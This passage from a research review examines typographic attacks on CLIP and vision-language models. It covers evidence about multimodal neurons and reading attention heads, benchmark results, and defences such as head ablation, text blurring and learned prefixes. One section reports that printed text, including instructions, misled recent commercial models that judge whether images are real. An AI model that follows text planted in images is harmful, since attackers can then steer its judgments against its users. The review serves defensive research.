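The attacks show that written words cause errors, since the photographs are otherwise the same, but they don't show that multimodal neurons are responsible. OpenAI wrote of fooling the model by "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but the researchers did this by adding text, which changes the activations of many other neurons too. A direct test would add "$$$" to the poodle photograph while holding the finance neuron at its original activation. If the model then recognised the poodle, that would show the neuron was necessary for the error. Goh and colleagues do not report such a test.

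The researchers do have good indirect evidence. They chose three of the four attacks in the table by looking at what activated particular neurons, and all three worked on a sizeable share of photographs. The linear probe also doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so its errors must come from an overlap between the image encoder's features for words and for objects, not from matching the written word to the same word in a description. But the search through category names also found effective attacks, and it didn't require looking at any neurons.

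In another experiment, the team changed neurons directly. For several emotion words, they found the neuron that contributed most to the word's score, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score went up. So a single neuron can influence CLIP's answer. It is unclear how much a typographic attack depends on one neuron, because the relevant information may be spread over many. For instance, OpenAI noted that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron.

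Teker and colleagues came closer to a causal test by editing CLIP's image embeddings. To replace one word with another, they subtracted the average embedding of all images containing the first word from an image's embedding, then added the average for the second word. In every case, the edited embedding was closer to the new word's description than to the old one's. The same procedure for ink colours succeeded only 36.67% of the time. This shows that the embedding represents words more strongly and distinctly than ink colours, though the researchers say their method probably underestimates how well colours can be edited. The experiment gives little evidence about which neurons are responsible, because it edits only the encoder's final output.

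There is also some doubt about how much word meaning contributes. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, compared pairs of words that mean the same but look different with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Later layers were better at telling meanings apart, but mostly because they were better at telling spellings apart. A clear distinction by meaning appeared only in the final block. This fits with the neurons Goh and colleagues studied, which are also near the end of the network. Spelling alone can't explain why adding "trash" to a photograph makes the model classify it as a waste container, but it may explain many attacks in which the added word is a category name.

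The neurons probably contribute to the errors, but nobody has shown that they are the main cause. Later researchers did run a causal test in CLIP's vision transformers, but they switched off attention heads rather than neurons.

### Attacks on photographs of real objects

*SCAM*, a dataset by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), gives a better idea of how often ordinary handwriting misleads CLIP. It contains 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The team made a second version of every photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note. The model has to choose between the object's name and the written word, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

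Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's original models did much worse. The table also includes vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered (%) | Accuracy with the word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 96.5 | 60.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50x4 | 98.2 | 32.9 |
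| OpenAI CLIP, RN50x64 | 99.0 | 32.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 (512 pixels) | 99.7 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

RN50x4, the model in which Goh and colleagues studied neurons, chose the written word about two times out of three. Of OpenAI's nine models, RN50x64, which had the best scores on Rendered SST2, was misled most often, and ViT-B/32, which had the lowest probe score on that test, was misled least often. Among the other seven, the ranking by score doesn't closely match the ranking by how often each model was misled.

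Goh and colleagues had argued that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. *SCAM* didn't examine neurons, but its results suggest that a model must be able to read before words can mislead it. Seven of the ViT-B/32 models it tested had trained on only 128 million samples, fewer than the roughly 200 million at which Park and colleagues saw reading appear. The handwritten words changed these models' accuracy by less than two points. All seven scored about 90% with the word visible, far better than any of OpenAI's models, although they were worse than OpenAI's models at recognising the objects when the word was covered.

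How easily written words mislead a model depends on more than its reading ability. SigLIP's encoders read well, yet handwriting misled them much less than it misled OpenAI's. The training data also matter. Two ViT-B/16 models had the same design and trained on the same number of samples, but one used unfiltered data and the other used pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly. With the word visible, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 88.7% and the other scored 71.2%. This fits CLIP's tendency to give high scores to parrot captions, which repeat text shown in the image.

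Larger notes misled the models more, and models with smaller patches were generally misled more often. The number of parameters made no clear difference. Typed words added digitally lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, so experiments with digital text, though much easier to run, may overstate the effect of handwriting on CLIP-type models.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models built on CLIP can make the same mistakes. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA, which has a CLIP encoder. A single word printed on each photograph lowered LLaVA's accuracy at recognising objects from 97.8% to 35.6%. Wrong colour names and numbers also misled it when it had to name an object's colour or count things.

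Yet LLaVA could partly distinguish the object from the label in images where CLIP failed with the same encoder. In one example, a photograph of a cat had the word "dog" printed on it. CLIP chose "an image of a dog" when the only other option was "an image of a cat". It answered correctly when the options included "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". In a test on 500 photographs, adding options of this kind improved accuracy by 30% for a base-sized CLIP and 58% for a large one.

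So the written word doesn't erase the cat from CLIP's embedding. When one short option matches the cat and the other matches the word, the word has the stronger effect. When both options mention the word, it no longer favors either one, and the choice depends on the animal. This remedy has limited practical use because whoever writes the options has to know the misleading word in advance. Another advantage of LLaVA over CLIP is that it receives features for individual patches of the image instead of one embedding for the whole image.

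The *SCAM* results also show that the encoder alone doesn't determine how easily written words mislead a model. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. That encoder scored 33.9% as part of CLIP, but LLaVA scored 58.4% with a small language model and 84.9% with a large one. The larger LLaVA models both read better and make fewer errors. The team also built a LLaVA with an encoder that was much harder to mislead when tested by itself, but this version scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. They tried this with only one small language model.

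Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues found similar evidence in newer models in *Read or Ignore?* (2025). They printed the name of an absent object on each photograph and offered it as one of four answers. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 96.1% to 72.4%, and names of objects similar to the real one misled it more than names of very different ones. In a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retraining only the language model raised accuracy on the altered photographs from 65.9% to 98.5%, while retraining only the encoder did not help. The encoder must therefore already have been supplying enough information about the object, which the language model had not been using properly.

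Colour words also still confuse some of these models. Teker and colleagues asked six vision-language models to name the ink colour of printed colour words. When the ink didn't match the word, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, and LLaVA named it 54.4% of the time. Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 60.0% with a short question about the ink colour, but only 31.1% with a longer one that told the model to ignore the written word. Similarly, Westerhoff and colleagues found that a warning about typographic attacks made little difference on *SCAM*.

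All six of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may not share their failures. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models. They read text in images almost perfectly and named its colour nearly as well, but they were poor at recognising font styles.

Written words can still mislead recent commercial models. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 by asking whether pictures were real or fake. Added text caused many errors, and text that named an answer or gave an instruction worked better than random text. The attack is probably easier on this task than on *SCAM*, where the object is in plain view, because a convincing fake offers little visible evidence against a label marking it as real.

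## The attention heads that read, and what is lost when they are switched off

Written words mislead CLIP because they affect the same embedding as the objects in the picture. A developer could prevent this if the encoder represented spelling and appearance separately at some stage, where the spelling could be removed without affecting the appearance. Researchers first looked for this separation in the final embedding, and later in the attention heads of CLIP's vision transformers.

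### Separating spelling from appearance

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, began with two tests of ViT-B/32. In the first, they left out the text encoder and matched photographs with pictures of written category names. On ImageNet, the closest picture showed the right name 10.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, so the image encoder places a written word somewhat near photographs of what it names. In the second, CLIP was shown a picture of a string and had to find the typed version among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded 76.4% of the time with real words and 61.8% with random letters. It had probably never seen those random strings, so it must be able to recognise letters even when the string has no meaning.

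The team then tried to split the embedding in two by multiplying its 512 numbers by learned matrices, each of which produced a shorter list. They trained one matrix to keep spelling, by bringing the result for a picture of a word close to the result for the typed word. They trained the other to discard spelling, by bringing the result for a photograph with a word printed on it close to the result for the same photograph without the word. A penalty kept each matrix nearly orthogonal, so that it selected part of the embedding without distorting it. Results were much worse without this penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

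| Embedding | ImageNet photographs | The same photographs with text added | Finding the typed word, real words | Finding the typed word, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (512 numbers) | 56.7 | 33.0 | 76.3 | 61.9 |
| Spelling kept (64 numbers) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Spelling discarded (256 numbers) | 50.4 | 40.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

CLIP's image embedding can be reduced to 64 numbers that are better for reading text than the full embedding and contain almost nothing useful for recognising objects. Using a matrix to remove spelling information from the embedding raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels. The same matrix lowered accuracy by six points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the separation isn't perfect. The matrix acts only on the encoder's output, so it doesn't show how information about the words got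 there.

### Finding the heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the route that information about written words takes through the image encoder. They used vision transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models. Each transformer has a vector for each patch of the image and one for the class token, which yields the image embedding. In each layer, the heads of an attention block copy information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network, processes each position separately. So information about a word can reach the class token only through attention.

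To find where in the network information about printed words reaches the class token, the team printed wrong category names at random places on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model, though with only 100 possible words, it was possible to identify the word without every letter. Accuracy consistently rose after attention blocks and tended to fall after MLP blocks, so the team looked for the cause among the attention heads.

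For each head, the class token has a set of attention weights that add up to one, spread over the patches and the class token itself. The Typographic Attention Score measures how much of the attention to patches goes to writing. For head *i* in layer *ℓ* it is

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where *A*\* is the weight on patch *t* of image *x*, and 𝟙(*t*) is 1 if that patch contains writing and 0 otherwise. The images in 𝒟 were 10,000 photographs with text added across the bottom two rows of patches. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on the text and 0.1 on the other patches. That image adds 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, to the head's score. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 14-by-14 grid would get only 0.14, because two of the fourteen rows contain text.

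In the base-sized model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy jumped only after the layers that contain these heads.

A head that attends to text doesn't necessarily cause errors, so the team tested the heads in order of score. They switched off each head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, without changing the patches. They left the head off if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text, and otherwise restored it before trying the next. They stopped when switching off another head would have lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to a full point below the original model's, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

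### Do these heads cause the errors?

The highest-scoring head in the base-sized model attends more to image patches when the image contains writing. Otherwise it attends more to the class token, which brings in nothing from the image. The head also attended strongly to patches in some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

This suggested a causal test. In the selected heads, Hufe and colleagues replaced the attention weights with

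$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell}=\left[\alpha,\;\; A^{*}_{i,\ell}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert A^{*}_{i,\ell}\rVert}\right]$$

The first entry is the class token's attention to itself, and the rest is its attention to the patches, rescaled to keep the total at one. For the head in the example above, raising *α* from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the attention on the text from 0.3 to 0.075. The higher *α* was, the less the written word influenced CLIP's answer. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts the equation.) Since the image stayed the same, the change must come from these heads. The earlier study of multimodal neurons had no comparable test.

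The table below shows the results of switching the heads off completely. The last column gives results on IIIT5K, the set of cropped words, with a short list of candidates for each image.

| Model | Heads off | Accuracy with misleading text (%) | Change on ordinary ImageNet-100 (points) | Word recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | +0.6 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | −0.2 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
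| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | −0.3 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | −0.7 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | −0.3 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

ViT-G gained the most on images with misleading text, at 22.06 points. No model lost as much as a point on ordinary ImageNet-100, and none had more than 10.1% of its heads switched off. ViT-L lost slightly more on finer categories, dropping 1.7 points on types of aircraft and 1.2 on food.

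### How much reading is lost

Reading accuracy fell much more. ViT-B and ViT-L each lost about 30 points on the word test, roughly half their original accuracy. ViT-L and ViT-H became more robust by about the same amount, but ViT-L lost two and a half times as many points in reading as ViT-H.

None of the models stopped reading altogether, so other heads must also carry information about words to the class token, perhaps because they carry information about objects too. The selection procedure would leave such heads on, since switching them off would harm ordinary recognition.

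Hufe and colleagues recommend these altered models only where misleading text is a greater danger than an inability to read. In one of their examples, a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81.4%. Diagnosis from such pictures requires little reading, so losing that ability is easy to accept.

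A simpler defence is to blur any text in an image before CLIP processes it. In an appendix, the team did this using ordinary OCR software to find the text. Blurring beat switching off heads in all five models, with the largest gap in ViT-G (79.6% against 68.8%), and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 0.3 points. However, it adds a processing step for every image, whereas the heads need to be found only once. Blurring also prevents CLIP from reading the text, but a developer can turn it off without needing a second model.

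### Comparison with trained defences

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the written descriptions but did not change the image encoder. They trained a single vector that works like an invented word placed before the category name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The training aimed to make descriptions with the prefix match the right objects in photographs with misleading text and, on ordinary photographs, give nearly the same probabilities as descriptions without it.

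Hufe and colleagues trained this prefix for ViT-L and compared it with their own method on three sets of photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten notes. Materzyńska and colleagues collected the Disentangling set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| ViT-L | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 79.8 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 81.7 |
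| Heads switched off | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

Switching off heads did better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and PAINT, but 22 points worse on Disentangling. RTA-100 is the most varied of the three datasets, with 1,000 images in 100 categories. Disentangling has only 20 objects and eight misleading words, so trouble with a single word can affect many of its photographs. That may explain why its result is so different, although the paper doesn't investigate it.

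Defense-Prefix also leaves the writing in the image embedding, so a user who wants CLIP to read it can omit the prefix. These scores don't measure that advantage.

Azuma and Matsui compared three earlier defences on ViT-B/32, where the original model averaged 46.8% on the same three sets of real photographs. The matrix that discards spelling raised this to 63.6%, and Defense-Prefix to 64.5%. Fine-tuning the encoder on images with misleading text, then averaging its weights with the original ones, raised it to only 55.0%. But fine-tuning did best when the misleading text was digital, with 49.9% compared with 44.2% for Defense-Prefix and 37.4% for the matrix. On ten ordinary datasets, the matrix lowered average accuracy by 12 points, fine-tuning by two and Defense-Prefix by less than one.

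In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked on features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They suppressed the features that respond to text and reported better results than earlier defences. On this task and two others, suppression worked best in the middle layers.

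### Two newer ways to find the heads

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on. For example, a head could attend to a patch with writing and copy only its background colour. Two 2026 papers by the same team try to measure what heads pass on.

In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested each head with random directions in the space of its output. Let *V<sub>j</sub>* be the strength of one such direction in the information from patch *j*, and let *F* be its average over all positions, weighted by attention. The effect of slightly raising the head's attention score for patch *j* is

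$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the attention score before conversion into the weight *A<sub>j</sub>*. The result is large only if the head attends to the patch and the patch has more of this property than average. The team averaged the positive values over patches with text, did the same for patches without text, and calculated the text's share of the two averages combined. Many random directions mean nothing in particular, but if a head mostly carries information about writing, its average share comes out high. The search covers the last fifth of the layers, uses 1,280 images without category labels, and takes less than a minute per model.

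In November, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random directions with learned features, using a separate sparse encoder for each head. It also introduced a way to select heads without adding any text to images. Heads whose features are active on dissimilar pictures are likely to be reading heads, because a feature for a certain sequence of letters is active on all sorts of pictures that contain it, whereas a feature for, say, Siamese cats is active on pictures that resemble each other. The team measured this similarity with the Clarity Score, which other researchers had devised to evaluate learned features.

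Both papers then set *α* to 1 in the selected heads, so the class token receives no information from the patches through those heads. The table shows accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
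| Random directions (July) | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Learned features, text share (November) | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| Learned features, Clarity Score (November) | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 80.5 |

The newer selections match or beat both older methods on average. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling. But the learned features have no clear advantage over random directions. The two papers evaluated the models slightly differently (the original models averaged about 51% on Disentangling in July), so small differences between their results mean little.

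Switching off the heads selected by Clarity Score lowered the largest model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points. To reduce this loss, Liu and colleagues suppressed a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. This cut the loss to 0.4 points but also lowered the average on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

The November paper also has the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. For each model, the team suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the Clarity Score selection. The average effect on accuracy for photographs with misleading text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the selected heads beat suppressing the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

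Different studies may identify different reading heads. In the base-sized model, Dyslexify's highest-scoring head is in layer 6 of 12, a layer the 2026 papers did not search. Yet the July method reached 68.7% on RTA-100 with that model, almost the same as Dyslexify's published 68.3%. It seems possible to interrupt the route from a written word to CLIP's answer at more than one point.

Neither 2026 paper reports how much of their reading ability the models lose. Switching off the heads they select generally reduces the influence of words more than Dyslexify does, so the loss could also be larger. A fair comparison of the methods would have to include it.

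### Why this helps vision-language models less

All of these interventions in CLIP protect only the class token. Hufe and colleagues point out that vision-language models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which still contain the writing. In their July paper, Liu and colleagues therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero for every patch. They tested this on the image encoders of three model families, using questions about objects in images with misleading text.

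The gains were small. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in Qwen3-VL, by 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 in InternVL3.5. For CLIP models, the same paper reports gains of 8 to 36 points on photographs of real objects.

It's also doubtful that the gains depend on finding the right heads. In their November paper, Liu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with the selected heads switched off, and then with one random set of the same size switched off. On the easy questions, accuracy was 50.7% with no heads off, 51.7% with the selected heads off and 51.8% with the random ones off. Switching off the selected heads did better only on the hard questions, where accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 46.0% for the random set and 46.7% for the original model.

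So the 2026 papers have not overcome the limitation. Text in an image can reach the language model through too many patches and heads. The encoder also may not be the main problem, since Waseda and colleagues, whose benchmark both papers used, had almost eliminated such errors in a related Qwen model by retraining only its language model.

### Reading heads and multimodal neurons

Attention heads that specialise in written text could easily coexist with neurons that respond to both words and objects, because a head moves information from one position to another, while a neuron responds to a combination of the information that has reached it. Some heads could bring information about a written word to the class token, others could bring information about an object, and later layers could combine the two in features that respond to either.

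Several findings fit this account. The word reaches the class token late, mostly through a small group of heads. Those heads seem to respond more to the form of writing than to its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of ViT-B/16's heads by the text-share measure stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). Wang and Ma found a clear distinction by meaning only in the final block. In the finished embedding, spelling is largely separable from appearance, even though a written word still lies near photographs of what it names.

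But this evidence comes from different models. Goh and colleagues studied neurons in one of OpenAI's ResNets, whereas the studies of heads used vision transformers, mostly OpenCLIP's. None of these studies traces a word through a reading head to a multimodal neuron in the same network. A direct test would be to find units in a vision transformer that respond to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider", then switch off the reading heads. If the two routes meet late, those units should respond much less to the word but about as strongly as before to the photographs.

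Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) trace such routes in *Seeing Through Circuits* by mapping the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks and removing those that a given behaviour doesn't need. They have used this method to find the connections behind typographic attacks in CLIP and to weaken the attacks. Their maps include the MLP blocks, which Dyslexify left out of its search, so the maps could be used to show where information from the reading heads goes next.
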